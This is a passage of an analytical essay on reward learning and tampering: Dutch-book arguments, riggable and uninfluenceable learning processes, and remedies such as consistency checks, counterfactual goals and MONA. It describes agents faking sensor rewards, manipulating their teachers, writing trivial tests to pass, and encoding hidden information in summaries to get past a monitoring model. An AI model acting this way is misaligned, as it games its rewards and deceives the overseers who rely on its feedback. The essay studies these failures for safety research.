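Looking ahead is another defence, but only against bets spread over time. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher argue that an agent would foresee the whole sequence and decline the opening bets. If the feedback service knows that it will buy back at $0.90 what it now sells at $0.70, it can refuse to sell. But refusing doesn't stop its later self from overpaying. Under P, the trader's ticket is worth $0.70 even after a tick, and the service expects to pay $0.90 for it with probability 0.95. Unless the service can control its later trades,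 it would pay up to $0.19 to keep the trader away, like the buyer who pays on Monday to cancel Tuesday's sale.

Another reply is that an agent's probabilities may change while it deliberates. Schwarz develops this reply in *A dutch book against CDT?*, in response to a case by Arif Ahmed. An agent can press a button, which costs it $1 if a reliable predictor foresaw the press and earns it $1 if the predictor expected no press. Whether or not it presses, it can then bet that the prediction was right, winning $0.50 or losing $1.50. Ahmed assumes that it will take this bet because it trusts the predictor. If it presses and then bets, it loses $0.50 whatever the prediction was. But if the agent starts out 70% sure that the predictor expected a press, it expects to lose $0.90 by not pressing and then betting, so it presses.

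Schwarz replies that the agent shouldn't still hold the 70% after deliberating. As it comes to favour not pressing, it also becomes confident that the predictor foresaw this, and it can then expect to win $0.50. Pressing may be a stable decision too, but in Schwarz's preferred version of the theory, the agent chooses the best of the stable options. This reply doesn't help the buyer of boxes, who never settles on a decision. The more the buyer leans towards box 1, the more likely it thinks box 2 is to be full, and vice versa.

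Deliberation also won't help the café if its two forecasts come from separate components. Deliberation works in Ahmed's case because the agent's belief about the prediction depends on its belief about its own choice. But if Q is a trained network that doesn't take P's conclusions as input, Q will still give rain a probability of 0.4 however long the café deliberates using P.

Finally, some philosophers say that the loss matters only because it shows that the agent values the same thing in two incompatible ways. Skyrms, in *Coherence*, says that worries about whether a cunning bettor will turn up concern the "dramatic device" and not the underlying logic. On this view, an agent that refused to bet would still be inconsistent, though the inconsistency would be hidden.

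Christensen accepts this for one person at one time, but not for Dutch books over time. He thinks a person's earlier and later selves can disagree about the weather without either being irrational, just as a husband and wife can. Briggs replies that planning and inference require earlier and later selves to fit together better than two different people do. Miller compares all these cases to a computer system whose processors have to agree but report different values. A processor in this sense can be a separate component or a later state of the same system, so on Miller's account the rain tickets and the three-bet strategy exploit the same kind of failure. Two components can't settle a disagreement by voting, and in the general version of the problem, a system needs at least four components to tolerate one that is faulty.

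Christensen's defence seems weak for a machine whose parts spend from one account on behalf of one owner. The café's owner doesn't care that each forecast is consistent on its own. But a machine with two models can still set a single price for each bet. An agent that uses one fixed composite objective throughout avoids these Dutch books, because it prices every bet by P and uses Q only to decide how much it values each outcome. If the feedback service worked this way and also counted money, it would price the ticket on satisfaction at $0.70 both before and after the tick, so the trader couldn't exploit it. It would still send out pre-ticked forms, because consistent prices prevent a sure loss but don't make the agent's bets sensible. Even an agent designed to ignore its shutdown button can have consistent prices while betting far too much that nobody will press it.

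## How an agent can steer its own goal estimates

The gap between P and Q that makes pre-ticked forms attractive also lets an agent with several candidate goals settle on the easiest one to satisfy. Everitt and Hutter work through a case in which the agent settles on a goal it had good reason to doubt.

### Losing at chess on purpose

Their agent plays chess but is not certain what its makers want. It considers two utility functions, u₁ and u₂. A lost game is worth −1 under u₁ and 1 under u₂, and a neutral position is worth 0 under both. The true goal is u₁, and the goal model correctly gives it the higher probability, with Q(u₁) = 2/3 and Q(u₂) = 1/3. The agent can bring about either a neutral position or a loss, and can set its reward sensor to report −1, 0 or 1. P predicts the results of both choices perfectly.

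The goal model treats the reported reward as the true value of the position. If the agent has lost and the sensor reports 1, then u₁ must be wrong, since it would have given −1:

> Q(u₂ | loss, 1) = (1/3 × 1) / (2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 1) = 1

The agent scores the future by the estimate it will hold then, so a loss with a faked reward is worth u₂(loss) = 1.

| What the agent does | Value by the agent's formula | Value under the true goal |
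|---|---|---|
| Reaches a neutral position | 0 | 0 |
| Loses and leaves the sensor alone | −1/3 | −1 |
| Loses and fakes a reward of 1 | 1 | −1 |

The middle row relies on Everitt and Hutter's assumption that P and Q agree about rewards as long as the sensor works. An honest loss then brings a reward of −1 with probability 2/3 and 1 with probability 1/3, which averages to −1/3. Tampering breaks this agreement, because P assigns the faked reward of 1 a probability of 1, while Q assigns a reward of 1 in a lost game a probability of 1/3. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which raises u₂ from 1/3 to 1.

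The agent loses on purpose because a lost position is the only one in which a high reward is consistent with some candidate goal. It could fake a 1 from a neutral position, but neither candidate goal values a neutral position at 1, so that report would be inconsistent with both.

The example is an instance of a general result. In Everitt and Hutter's goal model, a reward of r in state s eliminates every utility function except those for which u(s) = r. Whatever goals remain, they all value s at r, so

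> Σ Q(u | s,r) u(s) = r

The value of an action is then the reward the agent expects its sensor to report. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises the same quantity, so learning a goal has not protected the agent against wireheading. In a small simulation with rewards from −3 to 3, Everitt and Hutter let a plain reward maximiser choose among 20 states, some of which had a distorted sensor. It always chose a state whose sensor reported 3.

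They expect similar trouble for agents that learn from a person's behaviour or recommendations, because such an agent can also manipulate what it observes. However, their calculation covers only one action followed by one reward. An agent that acts many times can decide whom to ask, when, and whether to ask at all.

### What it means to rig a learning process

Armstrong and colleagues define the terms for these longer interactions. An environment μ specifies how the world responds to anything the agent might do, and P is a probability distribution over the possible environments. For each complete history h, Q gives the probability of each candidate reward function R. The agent picks a policy π, which together with P determines how likely each history is.

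For a process to be uninfluenceable, so that it only discovers facts beyond the agent's control, there has to be a distribution η(R | μ), giving the probability of each goal in each environment, such that for every history

> Q(R | h) = Σ P(μ | h) η(R | μ)

P appears on the right-hand side, so the goal model's conclusions about a fact must match those the planning model would reach.

Unriggability is a weaker requirement. Let E(h) be the average of the candidate reward functions, each weighted by its probability Q(R | h). The process is unriggable if

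> Σ P(h | π) E(h)

comes out the same for every policy π, from whatever point in the history the agent starts, and riggable if it doesn't. *Learning and manipulating learning*, a blog post that introduces the framework informally, describes the condition as conservation of expected evidence.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. To see why, substitute the first definition into the average:

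> Σ P(h | π) Q(R | h) = Σ P(h | π) Σ P(μ | h) η(R | μ)
>
> = Σ P(μ) η(R | μ)

The second line holds because P's later beliefs about the environment equal its current ones on average, whatever the agent does. The result therefore doesn't depend on the policy, so the agent can't expect to shift its goal in any particular direction.

### One rule under three sets of beliefs

The example of a child who asks a parent for career advice shows how much the planning model matters. The child adopts whichever goal the chosen parent names. The banker's goal is worth 10 to the child, and the doctor's is worth 1. This learning rule stays the same throughout the example, while the child's beliefs about the parents vary.

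| What the child believes | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

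If the parents agree, it makes no difference which of them the child asks. If the child knows that they disagree, asking teaches it nothing, and it chooses a career by choosing which parent to ask.

In the middle row, both parents are equally likely to say "banker", so the child can't push the expected goal either way. But the child can't be learning a fact about the environment. In one possible environment, the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor". If the child asks the mother and hears "banker", it becomes certain that the banker's goal is right. This environment is still possible, so the banker's goal would have to be the right one there. If the child instead asks the father and hears "doctor", the same reasoning makes the doctor's goal the right one in the same environment, but only one of the two can be right there.

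So a learning process that is uninfluenceable under one prior can be riggable under another. Armstrong and colleagues define both properties relative to a prior, and their examples establish this point, but the idea that riggability is a conflict between two models is an inference from their paper. For example, a designer who believes that parents always agree might write a rule that has a child adopt the answer of whichever parent it asks. Given the designer's belief, this is correct Bayesian inference. But if the designer installs the rule in a child who has lived with these parents and knows that they differ, the child will judge its goals with a model that fits the designer's beliefs while planning with its own.

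A slight difference in what the child expects each parent to say is enough to make it prefer asking one of them. Suppose the child thinks there is a 90% chance that the parents agree, with "banker" and "doctor" equally likely, and a 10% chance that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child therefore expects the mother to say "banker" with probability 0.55 and the father with probability 0.45. Asking her is worth 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 1 = 5.95 and asking him is worth 5.05, so the child would give up anything less than 0.9 in reward to ask the mother.

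Learning more about the parents can also create the problem. If all four combinations are equally likely, the rule is unriggable. But suppose the child reads the mother's diary and discovers that she will say "banker". The father is still equally likely to give either answer. The child can now rig the outcome, even though the planning model has improved and the learning rule hasn't changed.

The two-model reading covers only those riggable processes that come from a goal model that would have been right in another world. Other riggable processes involve no inference. *Why we want unbiased learning processes*, an earlier post on the same subject, describes an agent whose choice between two actions directly determines its reward function, whatever it observes. No set of beliefs about the world would make that rule a sound inference, because the environment does not affect the result.

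The nearest published support for this reading is Rohin Shah's May 2020 review of the paper in the Alignment Newsletter. He imagines a robot that infers what Alice likes from what she eats. Alice prefers apples to bananas, and the robot can grasp apples more easily. The robot throws away the bananas, watches Alice eat the only fruit left, and "infers" that she likes apples. Shah attributes the problem to training the actor but not the update rule, which leads the actor to learn to manipulate the rule. In the terms used here, P predicts that Alice will eat an apple whatever she likes, while Q treats the apple as a free choice. The conclusion happens to be true, but the robot would have reached the same conclusion about anyone.

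### Giving up reward for certain

An agent may steer its goal estimates even if doing so is a loss under every one of its candidate goals. A commenter on *Why we want unbiased learning processes* gives the example of an agent that can either give a person heroin or first ask whether they want to try it. If it gives them heroin, it sees their ecstatic expression and learns a goal that values heroin. If it asks, the person refuses, and the agent learns a goal that doesn't.

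| | Gives heroin | Asks first |
|---|---|---|
| Under the goal it would learn by giving heroin | 5 | 7 |
| Under the goal it would learn by asking | −1 | 1 |

Asking scores 2 more than giving heroin under either goal. But the agent judges each action by the goal it would learn from that action, so it compares the 5 for giving heroin with the 1 for asking, and gives the heroin. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent chooses one policy when another would score higher under every one of its possible goals.

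They prove that an agent with an unriggable process never does this, as long as it maximises the value of that process, and that for every riggable process, some relabelling of the goals would make the agent do it. A relabelling replaces each candidate goal with another and changes nothing else, so the agent sees the same evidence and updates at the same points. It must also preserve mixtures, so that an even mix of two goals becomes an even mix of their replacements.

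The proof constructs the relabelling from a point at which two actions, a and a′, lead to different expected goals. Such a point must exist if the process is riggable. Under all of the new goals, a′ scores exactly 1 more than a, and every other action scores 0. Action a scores 1 and a′ scores 2 under the goal that the agent expects to learn by doing a. They score −1 and 0 under the goal that it expects to learn by doing a′. The agent therefore compares 1 for a with 0 for a′ and does a, even though a′ would have scored 1 more under every goal it could have learned.

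Not every riggable agent will harm its own interests. The child who asks the mother first loses nothing under the banker's goal, because asking the father would also score 10 by that standard. Manipulation becomes a certain loss only with the extra penalty of 1 for asking her, which gave the earlier scores of 9 and 1. According to the theorem, nothing in the learning process itself prevents such a loss. Any protection has to come from the particular goals, and a designer who is using value learning because those goals are hard to specify will have trouble checking them.

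The words "with certainty" matter, because a sensible agent may well choose a policy that is worse on average for each of its goals. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* describes an agent that can either do nothing or find out which of two goals is right and pursue it at the expense of the other. Suppose doing nothing scores 0, and the second policy scores 1 under the right goal and −2 under the wrong one. If each goal is equally likely to be right beforehand, the second policy's expected score is −0.5 under each. The agent still prefers it to doing nothing, because it cares only about the right goal, and the policy always scores 1 under that goal.

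### Manipulation that leaves the average alone

An unriggable process can still give an agent a reason to manipulate its goals, even though the two theorems make unriggability look like a good target for designers. In a counterexample from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent is about to play chess, and a coin toss will decide its side and its goal. On heads it plays white and its goal is for white to win, and on tails it plays black and its goal is for black to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals without swapping the sides, so that heads means playing white and wanting black to win. Each goal still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. But losing a game of chess on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent makes the swap.

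The agent here satisfies conservation of expected evidence but still subverts its purpose. The condition restricts how likely each goal is overall, but not which goal the agent ends up with in which circumstances. In his review, Shah gives the everyday example of a student who can influence her teacher's deadlines. She might get early deadlines for her easy projects and late ones for her hard projects, without changing the number of early or late deadlines.

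*Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020) contrasts the framework with other accounts of tampering. In a comment on that post, Ryan Carey suggests that uninfluenceability is like requiring that a medical treatment have no effect on any individual patient, while unriggability is like requiring that it have no effect on average. A drug that cures half the patients and sickens the other half could pass the second test. Similarly, the swap before the coin toss changes the agent's goal in every game but leaves the average unchanged.

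An agent can also get around the condition by choosing its goal at random. *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, which contains an earlier version of the definition, describes an agent that can either wait for a person to confirm which of two goals is right or toss a coin. If the person is equally likely to name either goal, both methods give the same expected result, so a goal model that accepts either method is unriggable. But if the person is slow to answer, the agent will prefer to toss the coin and will become certain of a goal that nobody chose.

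According to a theorem in the 2020 paper, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent with the same expected goals after every history, and so the same best policy, if we allow a large enough set of environments. This shows that we can describe an unriggable process as learning a fact, but not that anybody cares about that fact. Take the child who thinks all four combinations of the parents' answers are equally likely. In the paper's equivalent version, if both parents would say "banker", the true goal is one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. If the parents would disagree, it is an even mix of the two rewards. After the child hears "banker" from the mother, these two goals average out to exactly the banker's reward, but no parent would want the first one for a child.

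### The experiments in a grid

Armstrong and colleagues set the career example in a four-by-three grid. Money lies one square north of the agent's starting point and a stethoscope one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker's goal, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor's, and every move subtracts 0.1 from the reward. The agent asks a parent by entering that parent's square, and the first answer settles its goal. Until then, the goal model stays evenly split between banker and doctor.

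The agent learned by Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error. The name is unrelated to the goal model Q. Armstrong and colleagues compared this standard agent with a counterfactual one, which pursues the goal that the mother would name if the agent went straight to her. They ran each version 1,000 times. The counterfactual agent's actions cannot change its goal, which Armstrong and colleagues treat as the correct one.

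| What the parents would say | Standard agent's policy | Its score by its own estimate | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
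| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Asks the father and obeys | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent makes a pointless trip. It acts as though it knows what the mother will say, but its goal model doesn't update until she says it, so it would value going straight to the money at only 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). It therefore takes five moves to get an answer that tells it nothing new, and ends up 0.4 worse off under both goals than if it had gone directly north.

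The second row shows the same flaw in reverse, with a larger loss. Both parents would say "doctor", so asking the nearer one and fetching the stethoscope would earn 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. If the agent doesn't ask, its estimate stays evenly split between the goals, which makes the money worth 5. It takes the money and credits itself with 4.9, but under the correct goal it earns no reward and takes the penalty for moving. Armstrong's cake-or-death agent avoided asking for the same reason.

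In the third row, the process is unriggable and the agent still does badly. It asks the father because he is closer. Half the time he agrees with the mother, and the agent averages 5.2. The other half, it pursues the wrong career and scores −0.3, so its true average is 2.45. This result depends heavily on treating the mother's answer as correct. If the father's were correct instead, the standard agent would average 5.2, and an agent that obeyed the mother would average 2.25. The experiment therefore shows that an unriggable agent will choose a teacher for convenience, but not that the convenient teacher is the wrong one.

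Anyone can work out all these scores by counting moves, but the 1,000 runs also show that Q-learning, a common learning algorithm, finds the manipulative policies unaided. Q-learning picks up which actions have led to better scores and needs no explicit forecast of what the parents will say, so an agent can exploit its goal model without containing anything we would recognise as a plan to do so. The grid is much weaker evidence about larger systems. The agent had only 36 combinations of position and belief to explore, and the size of each loss follows from the choice of 10 and 1 as rewards. A toy experiment like this can show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but not how often it would happen in a system whose designers hadn't made the reward for one goal ten times that for the other.

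### Objections to the framework

A long comment on *Learning and manipulating learning* argues that an agent can still have a reason to manipulate its teacher when its learning process is uninfluenceable. Suppose the process assigns probability 1 from the start to the goal of making the human teacher smile. Nothing can change that goal, so the process counts as uninfluenceable, but the agent has a strong incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The commenter thinks this mathematical approach is "most likely a dead end" and would prefer a model that explicitly separates the teacher's state of mind from the rest of the environment.

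The comment's objection can be taken further. If the designers of the feedback service had made its composite reward a fixed goal, the service would have an uninfluenceable process but would still send out the same pre-ticked forms. So the property guarantees nothing about behaviour unless the designers have also chosen the right thing to learn. "Dead end" still seems too strong, because the definitions identify real failures, such as the pointless trip to the mother. They are better understood as a check on one part of a design.

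*Learning and manipulating learning* partly concedes the point with a puzzle about two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI wants to find out from them whether people prefer cake or death. If it asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is learning in the proper sense, since what that guard says is a fact about the world, but it will be wrong half the time. A more careful AI might first work out which guard is truthful, and accept that guard's answer only once it is sure. This procedure is more accurate, but it is riggable. If the truthful guard is about to say "cake" and death is easier to maximise, the AI can stop investigating just before it becomes sure, or take control of the guard.

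Shah's objection concerns the remedy. If the trouble comes from training the actor alone, he suggests training the update rule along with it, as in assistance games. In such a game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's goal without being told what it is, and designers train its policy to maximise expected reward under a single prior over goals. The robot then benefits from gathering good information, not from distorting its own goal estimates. This in effect gives the agent one joint model instead of two, and the approach should work within that model. But Shah adds that bad things happen if the prior or the update rule inside the game is wrong.

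*Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, a reply to Shah and another commenter, focuses on that weakness. The post argues that an agent can't infer a person's preferences from the facts alone, so any update needs assumptions linking the person's behaviour to their preferences. Its author later noted that he had misunderstood Shah's point, and the two positions seem compatible. A joint model removes the gap between P and Q, but the designer still has to find true assumptions.

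Another remedy is to have the agent choose each action using its current estimate of the goal and update the estimate only after seeing the result. The commenter who gave the heroin example proposed this, and it solves that example because asking is better by 2 under any mix of the two goals. The reply was that the estimate still depends on the agent's past actions. The sandwich drone is also a problem for this remedy, because it never checks the address if it scores its plans by what it believes now.

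A deeper doubt is whether people have settled values for an agent to discover. An uninfluenceable process needs a fact that is already settled when the agent starts. In the comments on *Uninfluenceable learning agents*, one reader accepts that many narrow values are settled, such as whether someone is having a nice time or is in control of their AI systems. But the reader doubts that people have preferences about the distant future that are detailed enough to act on, and thinks they would have to construct them through long reflection. Another replies that such values are implicit in the algorithm a person's brain runs, and asks why anyone should care about the outcome of the reflection if they don't value it already. The first reader answers that the algorithm may produce both behaviour and long-term values without those values having caused any of the behaviour. If that is right, an agent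 that looks for the values behind a person's behaviour won't find the long-term ones. Neither reader persuaded the other, and it is hard to see what observation would settle the question.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent can influence those people. To make the process unriggable, designers therefore have to specify it rigorously in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". They would lose much of the freedom to correct the agent later, which is one of the main attractions of learning from people. Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for compromises that are "almost unriggable" and easier to adjust. By the same calculation as for the child with a 10% suspicion, a small departure from unriggability gives the agent only a small incentive to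 manipulate, as long as no goal is enormously easier to satisfy than the others.

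## Constraints that stop an agent exploiting the gap

An agent can detect tampering from the same disagreement between P and Q that gives it a reason to tamper. Before the feedback service sends out a pre-ticked form, it can calculate that P predicts a thumbs-up 95% of the time and that Q doesn't. Everitt and Hutter turn this comparison into a rule about which actions an agent may take.

### Allowing only actions on which the models agree

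They call an action consistency-preserving if, in every state s that it might lead to, both models give each possible reward r the same probability:

> P(r | s) = Q(r | s) whenever P(s | a) > 0

The agent discards every other action and picks the best of the rest by the usual value formula. This removes the incentive to tamper because, as before, the expected goal estimate can't shift if the two models agree about the evidence. For any candidate goal u and any state s that the action might lead to,

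> Σ P(r | s) Q(u | s,r) = Σ Q(u) Q(r | s,u)
>
> = Q(u)

The first line uses Bayes' rule and cancels P(r | s) against the equal Q(r | s). The second holds because the probabilities of the possible rewards add up to 1. Substituting the result into the value formula gives Everitt and Hutter's theorem:

> V(a) = Σ P(s | a) Q(u) u(s)

The reward no longer appears in the quantity the agent maximizes, so the agent gains nothing by faking it, but it can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare the agent to a woman checking a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change her belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Tampering is like holding up a picture of milk while she looks.

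An agent built to maximise the theorem's formula directly would plan by its current estimate and have a reason to resist learning. The rule avoids this because it keeps the usual value formula. It also only requires designers to compare two sets of probabilities, so they don't have to list the ways of tampering or find out which of the agent's internal states represent a broken sensor.

The theorem assumes that P and Q agree whenever the sensor works, and the feedback service doesn't meet this condition. For an honest service that satisfies 70% of users, P predicts a thumbs-up with probability 0.66 and Q with probability 0.5, so the rule would forbid honest forms as well as pre-ticked ones. Everitt and Hutter suggest fitting Q's prior to P in a few states where the sensor certainly works. If q is the new prior that the user is satisfied, then 0.9q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.66, so q = 0.7. The honest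 form now passes, and the pre-ticked one fails because P gives a thumbs-up probability 0.95 and Q gives it 0.66. But a flawless service also fails, because P gives 0.9 and Q still gives 0.66. To allow it, Q needs candidate goals that value the flawless service differently from the 70% one, and the designers need more states in which to fit them.

Everitt and Hutter tried the rule in a simulation with ten candidate utility functions and 20 states, which combine five situations with four sensors. One sensor is honest, one reverses the sign of the reward, one always reports −3, and one always reports 3. The constrained agent recovered Q accurately from two honest states, and in most settings only honest sensors passed its test, whereas the plain reward maximiser always chose a faked 3. This result confirms little beyond the algebra, because Everitt and Hutter built P from a prior over the same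 ten functions and an exact description of each sensor, so they knew that some Q would agree with it.

### What the rule misses

Some distorted sensors pass the test. In the chess example, every candidate goal assigns 0 to a neutral position, so a sensor that always reports 0 passes there, as does one that swaps 1 and −1, and neither does any harm. Everitt and Hutter write that both also pass after a loss, but this contradicts their definition. With priors of 2/3 and 1/3, P assigns probability 2/3 to the swapped sensor reporting 1, while Q assigns probability 1/3 to a 1. If the two goals were equally likely, the swapped sensor would pass and make the agent certain of the wrong goal. Everitt and Hutter defend the test by arguing that sensors rarely break unless the agent breaks them, which it has no reason to do under the theorem.

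Everitt and Hutter leave open whether the theorem extends from a single action to a sequence of actions, and how much protection remains if the models agree only approximately.

A worse problem is that the rule can't identify which model is at fault. In Armstrong's cake-or-death example, P is certain of the answer "cake" and Q isn't, so the rule forbids the agent to ask. Not asking passes the test, so the agent still causes the three deaths. The theorem's assumption excludes this case because the models disagree about an honest answer. But an agent could easily end up in this position if P keeps learning about people while Q updates only when they reply.

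### Conservation of expected ethics

The rule builds on Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics, which forbids actions that change the expected probability of any candidate goal. Ryan Carey notes, in a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of a 2016 post by Armstrong, that the philosopher Frank Arntzenius had already described roughly the same principle and called it Weak Desire Reflection.

Armstrong's 2015 paper also shows that the principle is too weak. Suppose the agent can make either cakes or deaths. It can make three of whichever is easier or one of the other, and it will find out which is easier before it acts. If it gives each goal a probability of 0.5, it expects to score 1.5 by making three of the easier thing. A reliable source is about to tell it that the harder thing is the right one. If it listens, it will make one of the harder thing and score 1, so it prefers not to listen.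 The principle doesn't rule this out, because cake and death are equally likely to be the harder option, so each goal's expected probability is 0.5 whether or not the agent listens.

Armstrong therefore requires the expected probability to stay the same given any fact h:

> E[later Q(u) | h, a] = Q(u | h) for every action a

If listening would convince the agent that death is wrong whenever death is easy, then its goal model must already include that connection, so it gains nothing by refusing to listen. This condition also handles the case where the agent knows it will hear "cake", because it corrects Q instead of forbidding the question. But Armstrong admits that it isn't clear how to design such an agent and that the condition may be too strong to be useful.

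*Conservation of expected ethics isn't enough*, the post that Carey commented on, gives more alarming examples. An agent that learns by asking people questions could build a robot that randomly rewires them to give one answer or the other, or one that predicts their answer and rewires them to give the opposite. If both answers were equally likely to begin with, neither robot changes the average. The stronger condition excludes both robots, provided that what people would have said if left alone counts as one of the facts.

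### Learning what the evidence would have been

Another remedy is to define the agent's goal by what would have happened if nobody had turned it on. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with an envelope. If an agent is told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago, it can only find out what the envelope says. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write the contents itself. If the instruction refers to what someone would have written in an hour's time had nobody turned the agent on, the agent can still write its own message, but it learns nothing from doing so about what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

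To build such an agent, the designers choose a fixed default policy π₀, such as doing nothing. For each environment μ, they average what the original goal model would conclude if the agent followed that policy:

> η₀(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π₀, μ) Q(R | h)

The new goal model weights these averages by how likely each environment is, given the agent's actual history h:

> Q₀(R | h) = Σ P(μ | h) η₀(R | μ)

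The agent's actions now matter only because they provide evidence about which environment it is in. The resulting process meets the definition of uninfluenceable, no matter how easily the agent could have rigged the original one.

Suppose the feedback service satisfies 70% of users and its default policy is to send a blank form. It now has to estimate whether each user would have ticked that form, which has probability 0.66 under P. A pre-ticked form that comes back ticked provides no evidence, so the estimate stays at 0.628. A blank form gives the same expected estimate, so the service gains nothing by pre-ticking the form.

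The default policy can do the job badly. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a robot that gives out wristbands at a concert and later serves drinks. It gains 1 for serving someone with a wristband and loses 1 for serving someone without one. It also loses 1 if it asks for ID or if staff catch a mistaken wristband, but staff check only 1% of people. The robot gives everyone a wristband so it can sell more drinks.

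Armstrong and O'Rourke instead reward the robot according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot always checked ID. Always checking would score −1 per customer on average, but the robot never has to check. It gives wristbands and drinks to people it believes are old enough. Since it judges by looks, which are right two-thirds of the time, it still serves about a third of the teenagers. The remedy only stops it from giving out wristbands to create customers.

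The robot also stops responding to real wristbands, so if a manager confiscates one for a reason that an ID check wouldn't reveal, the robot will still serve the customer. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore consider the method unsuitable when people want to use the event to control the agent.

### When the counterfactual is wrong

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the agent knows the true environment. If its estimate differs from the truth, they say, the calculation has to use the agent's estimate. The less accurate model is needed because the proof works only if the same model interprets the evidence and forecasts it. Suppose the designers of the feedback service calculate the counterfactual with their own model, in which a tick on a pre-ticked form means as much as any other. The service then concludes from a ticked form that the user would have ticked a blank one. P still predicts that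 95% of pre-ticked forms will come back ticked, so the expected estimate is 0.86 again and the service goes back to ticking boxes.

An agent that uses the same wrong model to plan and to judge its goals has no reason to tamper, but it may pursue the wrong goal. If it is mistaken about what its makers would have written in the envelope, the real envelope can correct it only when the agent treats the contents as evidence about the imaginary one. Everitt and colleagues argue that an agent can learn about the imagined world from the real one if the same stable causal mechanisms operate in both. That seems reasonable for an agent that has just started, but it is harder to believe of one that has run for years and changed how the people around it think and answer.

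### One joint model

Everitt and Hutter also consider giving the agent a single set of probabilities for everything. Let r₀ be the reward that a person means to give and r the reward that the sensor reports. The joint model is

> P(u, s, r₀, r | a) = Q(u) P(s | a) Q(r₀ | s,u) P(r | s,r₀)

The factors are the probabilities of the goal, the state the action leads to, the intended reward r₀ given that goal and state, and the sensor's report. An agent that maximises the expected r₀ has no reason to tamper, since tampering affects only the last factor. Everitt and Hutter expected this would probably solve the wireheading problem directly.

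Their fear that designers could not specify how sensors go wrong applies to the last factor. This remedy needs a description of every way the sensor can fail, while the first needs just a few states in which the sensor certainly works. If the agent represents the world inside a neural network, people may not be able to tell which internal states mean that something is covering the camera.

The agent can't fill in the missing part from experience either. Everitt and colleagues point out that in a similar design, which they call direct learning, the agent never observes the true goal or the reward that follows from it. Its designers must therefore specify how the goal produces the evidence. One proposal is to assume that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but this doesn't describe evidence that the agent has corrupted. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may also dismiss a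 genuine correction as uninformative.

### Comparing designs with causal diagrams

Everitt and colleagues analyse several designs using causal influence diagrams, in which nodes stand for decisions, events and rewards, and arrows run from causes to effects. However capable an agent becomes, it can have an incentive to influence something only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's actions to a reward the agent is maximising. Such a path doesn't prove that the incentive exists, because the effect along it may be zero.

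The test case is a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program that computes the reward initially favours rocks. The program changes to favour diamonds if the agent visits the user, and the agent can also alter it by stepping on certain squares.

| Design | Reward program used to score the future | What the best policy does |
|---|---|---|
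| Ordinary learner | Whichever is in force at each later step | Makes the program reward both, then collects both |
| Current reward, foreseeing changes | The present one | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Current reward, ignoring changes | The present one, as if it would also guide all later actions | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Direct learning | The one the user intends, inferred from the correction | Visits the user, then collects diamonds |
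| Counterfactual | The one that would exist if the agent had simply gone to the user | Collects diamonds |

Everitt and colleagues derived these results by reasoning about optimal agents, not by training any. The results depend on certain conditions, for instance that the reward program affects the world only through the agent's actions. That condition fails if the agent can show its program to others, and the agent might then rewrite the program to persuade them that it will cooperate.

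An agent can also feed the reward program false information without changing the program itself, like a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug to appear to have arrived. To prevent this, Everitt and colleagues consider computing the reward from the agent's beliefs instead of its observations, an idea they credit to Bill Hibbard. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond to its camera can still know that no diamond is there. In effect, the goal model is then applied to the planning model's beliefs. This works only if the reward program interprets those beliefs correctly and the agent's observations sometimes reveal whether it has done the task.

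### Recent tests

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove the paths to later rewards by training an agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. They prove that such an agent has an incentive to control its current state and rewards but no incentive to control later ones.

The researchers tested MONA on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. This resembles the pre-ticked form, since the model helps to choose the evidence that will count in its favour. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but did better on held-out tests. In a grid environment adapted from an example by Armstrong, an agent learned to block a camera to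 collect a reward twice under ordinary training, but not under MONA.

MONA doesn't prevent tampering that earns reward within a single step, so a service that receives its reward as soon as the form comes back would still tick the box. The agent can also try to mislead the overseer. Tampering across several steps returned when the researchers based approval on actual results. In that experiment, one model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, and a second, frozen model decided on the loans. The first model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

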